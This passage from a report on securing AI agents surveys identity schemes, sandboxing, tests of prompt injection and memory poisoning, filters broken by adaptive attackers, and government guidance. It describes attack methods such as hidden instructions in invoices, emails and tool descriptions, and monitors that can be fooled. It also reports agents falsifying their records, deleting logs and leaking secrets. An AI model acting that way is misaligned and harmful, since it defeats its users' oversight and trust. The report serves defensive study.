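A company could combine some of these, using AIMS to identify its agents, ID-JAG to decide which applications they may reach, and OpenID Federation to decide whether to trust another company's agents. The main disagreement is over how much proof a service should demand. Kasselman and colleagues, who describe AIMS, treat secure hardware as useful but optional for compatible systems. Ganesan wants services to know how well each agent's key is protected and to refuse sensitive actions when that protection falls below a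 chosen level.

By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had adopted the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but adoption does not make it a finished standard. NIST has its own project on agent identity.

### Agent Authenticator, a proposal

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed the Agent Authenticator in November 2026. It adapts passkeys, which replace a person's passwords with a separate key for each website. Secure hardware on the person's device holds the keys, and the browser matches each key to its site, so a fake site can't collect them. An agent cannot use passkeys by itself, because every login needs a human gesture such as a fingerprint.

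In Ganesan's design, an authenticator separate from the agent holds one hardware-protected key for each service. A person uses their own passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the services and actions the agent may use, the expiry date and the actions that need fresh approval. When the model requests an action, the surrounding software takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a false one. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. For a sensitive action, it first sends a summary to the person's phone for approval, which covers only that action. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

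Nobody has fully implemented or measured the design. Ganesan provides an informal security analysis and judges that the design would have blocked three of five documented incidents and contained the other two. The three he counts as blocked include a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keys that never leave secure hardware would plausibly have prevented that theft. His judgements are less convincing for hijacked agents, which can still misuse whatever the mandate permits.

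Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so an attacker with administrator rights could bypass that check. Services would also have to accept the new credentials, and people would have to read the approval requests carefully. In the office assistant example, someone would see the account number before approving a payment but would still have to notice that it was wrong.

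### Sandboxing files and network access

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on the machine and over the network. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents one for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These servers often run with all the permissions of the user who started them. The system is modeled on Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs.

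Under AgentBound, each tool server comes with a list of general capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific folders and web addresses within those capabilities. AgentBound then places the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and settings. It looks up the network addresses of the approved sites and sets a firewall to block all other connections. If the agent requests something outside the declared capabilities, the system stops the run.

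The team had AI models draft the lists for 296 of the most popular tool servers, based on the servers' code and documentation. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. About three quarters did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% corresponds to 17 lists accepted and four rejected. For 48 servers, the researchers also wrote their own lists and compared them with the drafts. The two versions agreed on 96.5% of individual capabilities but matched completely for only 28 of the 48 servers.

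The team then tested malicious and vulnerable servers. With no sandbox, a server they had written stole a private login key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it out, and with full sandboxing it couldn't read the key at all. Across 14 further servers from public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight cases and missed them in five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and the sandbox could stop only some of them.

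One attack that the sandbox did not stop resembles the office assistant's problem. The description of a tool for telling the time contained an instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different address. Another tool then made the transfer through a service it was allowed to use. The sandbox could restrict which service the tool contacted, but it could not check whether the money was going to the right recipient.

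The AgentBound sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to common operations and a few tenths of a second to start-up. Delay is therefore a weak reason to avoid this kind of sandbox. AgentBound's security test is too small to show what share of real attacks the sandbox would block.

### Four open-source agents compared

Operating systems have long had to run untrusted programs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the language model as an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent as the operating system that must control it. In a study from May 2026, they tried 16 attacks on each of four agents. OpenClaw is the general-purpose agent from the *Agents of Chaos* study, and IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of it. Nanobot has a deliberately small code base. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container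 with extra controls.

The attacks came either from someone allowed to chat with the agent or from a malicious "skill", an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

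| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Data of other users and skills, and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's code, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
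| Logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The totals leave out attacks that did not apply, usually because the agent lacked the relevant feature. Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, failed all five tests of access to its code, settings and credentials, while the other three each failed at most one. But all four agents revealed one user's secret to another and sent unsolicited messages to outsiders. NemoClaw's container protects the host machine, but the users' conversations share that container.

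The team mostly used default settings because ordinary users are likely to run those. The exception was Nanobot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default. They turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it. Users who skip that step would probably get worse results.

The main tests used the open model Qwen3.5-122b. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked, but only five of the 16 on OpenClaw did. They did not rework the OpenClaw attacks for the new model, so a persistent attacker might do better. A more cautious model can make up for some missing controls, though an owner can't rely on that. In one IronClaw test, GPT-5.5 fetched another user's secret and blacked out only part of it in its answer.

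### Containers or virtual machines

Containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to hardware and files. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the shared kernel may be able to escape a container, but escaping a virtual machine usually also requires a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Containers generally start faster and use less memory than virtual machines.

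Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in Docker, the container software they used, could let an attacker bypass AgentBound. Neither they nor Pirch's team compared the protection of containers and virtual machines by running the same agents in both, so the choice has to be based on how the two technologies work. A virtual machine is safer for code from strangers or when several customers share the hardware. A well-configured container may be enough for a reviewed tool with narrow access.

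Neither helps if the agent can do harm through a connection it is allowed to use. Every agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own virtual machine, but most of the damage happened through email and chat. Pirch and colleagues advise deployers to apply the same rules to every outgoing channel, including web requests, messages and shell commands. Otherwise, an attacker can switch to an unguarded one.

### What these limits cost

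The first difficulty is setting up the rules. For the AgentBound study, two researchers each spent eight hours writing capability lists for 24 tool servers, or 20 minutes per server. At that rate, a company with 30 servers would need ten hours, plus time to review later updates. Kim and colleagues warn that complicated settings lead even technical users to make mistakes and grant too much access. According to the OpenID Foundation, identity teams report getting days rather than months to connect agents to company systems, so they reuse existing API keys.

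Strict rules can also break legitimate tasks. In the comparison of 48 tool servers, 23 of the 29 errors in the drafted lists were missing capabilities. In a system that blocks everything not on the list, such an omission can disable part of a tool until someone corrects it, and an impatient user may grant broad access instead.

Software can renew short-lived credentials automatically, so users don't have to log in constantly. But if the clerk's authorisation runs out during a long job, the job stops until the clerk returns. OAuth allows a longer-lasting "refresh token" for work that continues while the user is away, which avoids the interruption by extending the access. Approving every action is also a burden, because an agent may take hundreds or thousands in a session, and people soon approve requests without reading them. The OpenID Foundation prefers that people set rules in advance and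 that the agent pause for approval only in specified cases.

The hardest problem is that nobody may know which permissions a task needs until the agent has planned it. A deployer can't work out a complete list even from a skill because, as Pirch and colleagues explain, a skill describes how to reach a goal without fixing the tool calls.

AgentBound partly deals with this by fixing broad categories in advance and asking the user about particular folders and addresses at run time. This suits the Friday payment run, which changes little from week to week. It works less well if the clerk asks the assistant to "sort out the dispute with this supplier", which might involve old emails, contracts or a refund. The deployer could start the assistant with read-only access and have a person approve each new kind of action. That person would have to recognise when a request for more access came from a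 stranger's email rather than from the task.

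## How far can hijacking be prevented or caught?

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the office assistant still needs permission to pay invoices, and an attacker who controls it can misuse that permission. Developers and deployers therefore add defences against hijacking itself. Kim and colleagues found 60 papers from between 2023 and October 2025 that propose defences for agents. They argue that protecting single components does not secure the whole system, so deployers need several layers of defence.

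| Layer | What it does about a malicious invoice | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the invoice | Nothing in any single case |
| Filtering inputs | Tries to spot the instructions before the model reads them | Nothing against attacks it fails to recognise |
| Enforcement outside the model | Blocks payments to accounts that are not on an approved list | No action breaks the rule, if every request passes the check and the agent can't change the rule |
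| Human approval | Shows the clerk the payment before it goes out | Someone had a chance to stop it |
| Logging and rollback | Records what happened and restores earlier versions of files | A reliable record, if the agent can't alter it, and recovery of whatever has a backup |

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it examples of injected instructions and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. A filter is usually a second, smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. An easier method is to add wording to the prompt that marks which text to trust or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. All three rely on a model's judgement, so only testing can show how well they work.

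Until 2025, researchers mostly tested such defences on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks using adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise the attack until it works. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

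Two defences based on prompt wording let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. In the scenarios where the team compared these people with its automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the people together succeeded in all.

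These attackers had plenty of computing power, which a criminal may lack, and their automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who emails a forged invoice usually gets no such feedback. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also hold back more genuine invoices.

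In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

### Injection results from 2026

Models have improved since then, according to the system cards in which developers publish their test results. Digital Applied (2026), citing the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

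Attacks succeed more often when they arrive in material the agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of about 0.05% for attacks made directly in chat and 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that agents handle. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol.

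The same model can also be easier to hijack in some settings than in others. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful hijackings in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface.

Independent tests have generally produced higher figures. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* gives 100% for all five models on the benchmark's group-chat cases, though with only 15 cases the true rate could be as low as about 80%. Even so, a low overall rate doesn't mean an agent is safe in every channel.

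The broadest of these tests, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to generate attacks on agents with persistent memory, along with the files and websites each attack needed. Some attacks tried to get malicious text into the agent's memory, instructions or skills. Others started with the text already there and tested whether the agent acted on it during a later task. The team ran 300 cases on seven agents and tested five of those agents with several models.

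| Agent | Planting malicious text: attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Acting on planted text: attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
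| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

The team chose its test cases from attacks that had already succeeded against OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these rates do not measure how often an arbitrary attack would work. Of the attacks it generated, about 20% of those that planted text and 46% of those that started with planted text succeeded in that setup. The models tested were also older, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But each attack that worked cost no more than $0.10.

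The same study shows that an old benchmark can be misleading. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 1% of the time on two earlier tests, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On the new planting cases, OpenClaw failed more than 60% of the time with either model. A buyer who sees a rate this low should ask which attacks the developer tried, through which channel, and how many times.

### What happens over many attempts

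An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% success rate and 200 attempts:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The attacker has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 18%, which is a large improvement but still a serious risk if one success can empty an account.

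However, attempts may not be independent. Suppose a certain attack always works against the set-up of one company in a hundred and never works against the others. The average success rate is 1%, but 200 attempts on one randomly chosen company still have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack doesn't change the result.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface show a milder form of this. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given the attacker a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and near certainty long before 200. VentureBeat reports 78.6% after 200 attempts, so attacks evidently succeeded much more often in some scenarios than in others. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

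Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal can make the next attempt more likely to work. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher did this by repeatedly rewording instructions to an agent called Ash. An attack that works on one company may also work on others that use the same agent. Defenders can reduce the danger by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, though an attacker can switch to a new address. A success rate per attempt is therefore useful only alongside results for long series of attempts by attackers who adapt.

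### Enforcement outside the model

Repeated attempts don't make an attack more likely to get past a fixed rule in ordinary software, for the actions the rule covers. If a gateway allows payments only to approved accounts, it will refuse every request from a hijacked model to pay a fraudster, whether or not anyone has recognised the attack.

The rule covers only what its author thought of. The gateway would allow a second payment of the same invoice unless another rule forbids duplicates. The gateway would also fail if the assistant could reach the bank without going through it.

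In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed how much such gaps matter by testing ClawGuard, a tool that checks an agent's actions as it runs. ClawGuard stopped the attack in all 30 trials when poisoned memory led the agent to copy emails to an attacker, but the attack succeeded in 28 of 30 trials when the agent posted copies of messages in a chat instead.

Security features can also make an agent less useful. In the tests by Li and colleagues, SeClaw resisted attacks best but completed only about half of its tasks. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ZeroClaw completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw in the planting tests (75.3% versus 76.0%), and attacks on it succeeded much less often (18.7% versus 62.0%). With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, attacks on ZeroClaw succeeded 63.3% of the time, so its protection seems to depend partly on the model. A deployer should check for this before treating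 a product's security features as fixed rules.

### Separating reading from acting

ZoneClaw applies the division between reading and acting to an agent's memory. OpenClaw normally loads all its notes with equal authority, so a claim from a stranger's email can carry as much weight as the owner's instructions. ZoneClaw divides the memory into a policy that the agent can't change, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. It also splits the agent into four processes. In the office assistant, they would work like this:

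1. An observer reads the supplier's email and saves its claims, with their source, in the untrusted zone. It can't send messages or make payments.
2. A gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and the trusted zone. Only the gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone.
3. A planner breaks the clerk's request into steps without seeing the untrusted zone.
4. An executor carries out the steps, using only the policy and trusted memory.

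If an email says that all invoices should also go to an outside address, the assistant can remember that the email said so without acting on it.

Ma and colleagues tested four kinds of memory attack on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. In each trial, the agent met the malicious content during one task and then did a harmless task in a new session. The attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%) on ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 of 480 (1.25%) with ZoneClaw. The agent completed the later task in 458 of the 480 ZoneClaw trials. All six successful attacks on ZoneClaw occurred with GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus.

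The team also adapted four existing defences to the same problem and compared them using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Defence | Successful attacks in 120 trials | Tasks completed in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 71 |
| Monitoring what the agent writes to memory (Watcher) | 82 | 67 |
| Running the task a second time with the user's request hidden (MELON) | 97 | 67 |
| Checking actions as the agent takes them (ClawGuard) | 72 | 66 |
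| Dividing privileges between agents (PrivSep) | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 114 |

The last column makes ZoneClaw look better than it would in everyday use, because in half of the trials a successful attack meant a failed task. In the other half, the attack added a hidden action but left the task intact, so these trials better measure how much ZoneClaw interferes with normal work. In them, the unprotected agent completed 59 of 60 tasks and ZoneClaw completed 55. The researchers traced part of the loss to the handover from planner to executor. ZoneClaw also takes extra time because its processes run one after another, although it used fewer tokens than the other defences.

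A gatekeeper that rejected everything would also have blocked the attacks, but the agent could not have learned anything from its email. In a separate test with harmless emails, the gatekeeper accepted all three useful facts in each of 30 trials. In 30 trials with a malicious email, it never accepted the attacker's instruction.

Attackers who knew the design also failed in all 30 trials, across two strategies. That is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and Nasr's team gave its attackers many more chances to improve their attacks. The gatekeeper's decision also relies on a language model, and the prototype separates the processes through their prompts and tool settings rather than through the operating system. A false account number from a new supplier would be hard to catch, because trusted memory would hold no earlier number to compare it with.

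### When should a person approve an action?

Human approval can catch a harmful action that no rule forbids, such as paying a forged invoice from a new supplier. How well it works depends on who decides when to ask for approval, what the approver sees and how often requests come.

One option is to let the agent decide when to ask a person for confirmation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do this when their confidence drops. This helps when the agent is unsure, but a hijacked agent may be confident that it should follow the attacker's instruction. An agent may also ask the wrong person, as Ash did when it sought approval from a researcher who was not its owner.

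Users can decide for themselves which actions to allow, but someone tired of interruptions may approve a whole category in advance. It is safer for the deployer to set the rule and for software outside the model to apply it. OpenAI's Safe Url feature works in a similar way, according to Blockchain News. When it detects that ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, it either blocks the action or shows the user the exact data and requires confirmation, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

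Frequent requests make careful checking unrealistic. If an agent asks a clerk for approval 500 times a day and each check takes ten seconds, the clerk spends about 83 minutes a day checking. At one second each, the checks take just over eight minutes, but one second is too short to compare an account number with the company's records. If only one request in 500 is harmful, the clerk also learns that pressing "approve" is almost always right.

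Most requests may be fine, so a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without checking. A company can test whether staff check by inserting a few fake payment requests, with no real money at risk, and counting how many of the fakes they reject. Rejecting all ten out of ten would be some evidence that approval works, but if staff rejected only four, the company should send them fewer requests or show the important details more clearly.

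To keep the number down, deployers can reserve approval for actions with high stakes or consequences that are hard to undo. For the office assistant, that could look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an invoice as paid | Yes, from the file's history | Automatic, with a log entry |
| Pay a known supplier a usual amount | Sometimes | Automatic, with a limit on each payment and on the daily total |
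| Pay a new account or change a saved account number | Often not | Approval after a call to a phone number the company already had |
| Send customer records outside the company | No | Block, or approval by someone responsible for the data |

The daily total matters because a hijacked agent could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones. Approval also needs to cover the exact action the software will carry out, because approval is worthless if the assistant can change the account number after the clerk has agreed.

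### Monitoring, logging and rollback

Monitoring can catch an attack that has got past the other defences, but agents work fast. In the WorkOS leak, the agent had finished copying records in bulk before the company noticed. A person may read an alert too late to stop the attack. If a warning sign is clear, such as a sudden jump in the number of records an agent requests, software can suspend the agent's credentials before alerting a person.

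Developers can also use a language model to look for subtler signs, but the results for filters suggest that an attacker may be able to fool the monitor as well as the agent. A monitor should at least be able to read the actual tool calls, because agents sometimes falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

For the same reason, the agent should not be able to edit its logs. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered an entry. They also advise removing personal data from logs where possible, because a complete record of the agent's work can contain passwords and private messages. For the office assistant, a useful entry would include the document that led to a payment, the request the model made, the rule that allowed it and the name of anyone who approved it. With that information, an investigator could find other payments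 based on the same malicious email.

Rollback restores files, databases or settings to an earlier state. It requires backups that the agent can't delete, and staff need to practise using them. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a database it had deleted could be restored, so deployers shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what can be recovered.

Memory is harder to repair because, as Yang and colleagues found, a planted instruction can spread into later notes. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack removes every copy, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. If each note records its source, as in ZoneClaw's untrusted zone, the company can look for notes that came from the malicious email and may be able to keep the rest.

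Some effects lie outside the company's systems. Restoring the office assistant's files won't reverse a payment or take back a customer's details once a stranger has seen them. The company has to call the bank, replace any exposed credentials and warn the people affected.

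## What have governments advised, and what did their consultation show?

In 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The office assistant's tasks would probably not qualify, since it reads a company mailbox and pays invoices. NIST asked the public how to secure agents and received more than 80 substantive replies. By late October 2026, it had not issued security controls written for agents.

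### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the dangers of agentic AI into five groups in their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs, or someone impersonates it | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person using it |
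| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over its scheduling tool, and the attacker moves on to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a malicious request | An update agent installs a patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because an insider asked for both |
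| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until resources run short, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents share a payment decision, and scattered logs hide which one made the error |

The groups overlap. The agencies list the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but the update agent could delete them only because it had broad write access and followed instructions from someone outside the privileged IT group. Better training might make the agent more likely to refuse such a request, but removing its access to the logs would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had tried to comply.

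### Advice for designers, vendors and operators

The agencies want designers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation would keep a register of approved agents, and its systems would reject any key not on it. Designers should also separate agents by function and make sure that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move on to riskier work by itself.

Vendors and developers should test agents under varying conditions, such as with different tools or with other agents present. They should restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools and prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

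Operators should start an agent with little access and expand it gradually. The office assistant could spend its first months only matching invoices to orders, and receive the payment key once it had done so reliably. Operators should also keep logs where agents can't write to them, hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and check authorisation for every request.

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, and the agencies neither rank them nor estimate their cost, so a small company can't tell from the list where to begin. The practices also differ in how much protection they offer. The agencies recommend prompt injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but both depend on models that an attacker may be able to fool, as Nasr's team did with the filters it tested. By contrast, a log that the agent has no permission to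 edit stays intact even after a successful hijacking. The agencies acknowledge that input controls only partly reduce the risk, and they advise using several layers of defense.

### Are agents used only for low-risk tasks?

The agencies first note that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". A few paragraphs later, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The restriction was deliberate, because it also appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a July edition whose wording differs slightly elsewhere.

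Companies outside these sectors have also gone further than the advice allows. The OpenID Foundation group described insurers whose agents decide claims. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NIST's agent identity project, lists deploying code to live systems among the tasks companies now want agents to do. Fisher and Galluzzo write in a NIST blog post that many people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agents can reach whatever the user can. None of these sources counts deployments, so the share of agents doing sensitive work is unknown, but such work is clearly not rare.

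Taken literally, the advice would rule out almost any agent that reads email. The agencies also don't define "low-risk". They tell operators to rate each action by its likely impact and whether it can be reversed, but set no threshold.

Other parts of the guidance fit a looser reading. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and keep reassessing. They also recommend that high-stakes actions be approved by both a person and several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The advice makes most sense as a default that deployers need good reasons to depart from. The agencies have a good argument for this default, since they consider current evaluations so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible".

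A deployer has to apply the limit to the agent's access as well as its task. Scheduling meetings is a low-risk task, but a calendar bot that does it is not low-risk if it can read the whole company's meetings. For some repetitive work, the agencies suggest simplifying or dropping the process instead of giving it to an agent. For instance, a company that pays the same rent every month can set up a standing order.

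### Singapore and China

In January 2026 the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Organisations should choose suitable uses, then limit the agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. They should also define the points at which a person has to approve an action.

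These measures largely match the joint guidance, but Singapore sets no general rule that agents should do only low-risk work. This gives a company more freedom to use an agent like the office assistant, provided it can justify and control that use. It also relies more on the company's own judgement of the risk.

In February 2026, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured installations of OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their installations were reachable from the public internet and to strengthen authentication and access controls. Administrators can act on this advice the same day, but it doesn't help companies decide which tasks to give an agent.

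### What NIST has issued

NIST's work matters beyond the US government because many companies base their security programmes on its publications. Its main catalogue of security controls is Special Publication 800-53. An "overlay" selects some of these controls and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for agents could explain how to apply least privilege to a program that chooses its own steps.

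| Work | Started or published | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems | Concept paper, August 2025 | Proposed, with no public draft |
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed in March |
| Concept paper on agent identity | February 2026 | Comments summarised, project description still to come |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | A programme of research and consultation, not a standard |
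| Summary of the replies, AI 800-5 | May 2026 | Published, but contains no security requirements |

The overlays have taken longer than planned. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. In the outline, NIST (2026) placed the agent overlay last and expected to finish the series in 2027. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases on 20 October 2026. The update that day renamed the project because a September executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

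The identity project is also at an early stage. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software, or to an organisation. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. The agency now takes feedback continuously and has not yet decided whether a demonstration project is the best way to help.

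NIST launched the Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February to bring this work together. The initiative includes listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents (NIST, 2026). It also covers research on agent identity and security tests that would let customers compare products. In October, NIST's AI centre, by then named CAISSI, published practices for handling agent incidents.

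A company that wanted help from NIST in 2026 could therefore find blog posts, a draft on protecting tokens, and general controls that predate agents. It had to work out for itself how those controls apply to agents.

### Where the replies agreed

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the replies to the January request in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, the telecoms association USTelecom and the research centre CSET all argued for this. In NIST's summary, Riggs and colleagues report that respondents saw security concerns as a barrier to adoption. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

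Many respondents named prompt injection as the main threat and said a model's refusals are not a sufficient control. Some, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wanted at least one fixed rule enforced outside the model.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, illustrate what such a rule adds. The three work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In their example, a user asks an agent to read an email from Bob and confirm a meeting:

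1. A planning model fixes the steps before it sees the email. The agent will read the message, write "I'll be at the meeting" and reply to Bob.
2. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to send the reply, with the user's calendar, to an attacker. This can't add or remove steps.
3. The agent still has to take Bob's address from the email, so the instruction can trick it into using the attacker's address.
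4. Ordinary software compares the address with the user's approved contacts and blocks the message.

The fixed plan alone would not have stopped the attack. The check in step 4 works only if someone has written a suitable rule, and Hayum and colleagues expect most users won't write one. They want developers to include such rules by default. They also point out that software can't easily check a free-form summary, which an attacker could distort without breaking any rule.

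Respondents also broadly supported least privilege, isolation, and human approval requirements that vary with the stakes. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. If the office assistant handled 200 invoices a week, it would make about one error every five weeks at 99.9% reliability and about one every ten years at 99.999%.

The agreement partly reflects who replied. Most of the respondents that Wallsten and Oh Lam list are companies and trade associations, and several recommended what they sell. Okta, an identity company, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition, whose coding agent Devin runs in virtual machines, preferred virtual machines to containers. Such recommendations may still be right. Enforcement outside the model, for instance, is well supported by tests in which adaptive attackers defeated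 the alternatives. But the number of respondents who favour a measure is weak evidence that it works, and Wallsten and Oh Lam don't give exact counts for each position. They also warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses could favour the firm behind it.

### How prescriptive should guidance be?

The replies differed more over how far NIST should tell companies what to build. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade body for technology firms, wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and let industry choose the methods. It compared this to performance-based rules in aviation and asked for voluntary frameworks, with new laws only where existing ones leave a demonstrable gap. It also warned that mandatory public disclosure of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

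Anthropic (2026) likewise asked for "facilitation over prescription". It argued that developers are still trying out very different kinds of agent, so detailed requirements could lock in a poor design. It said NIST should instead concentrate on definitions, measurement and sharing what companies learn.

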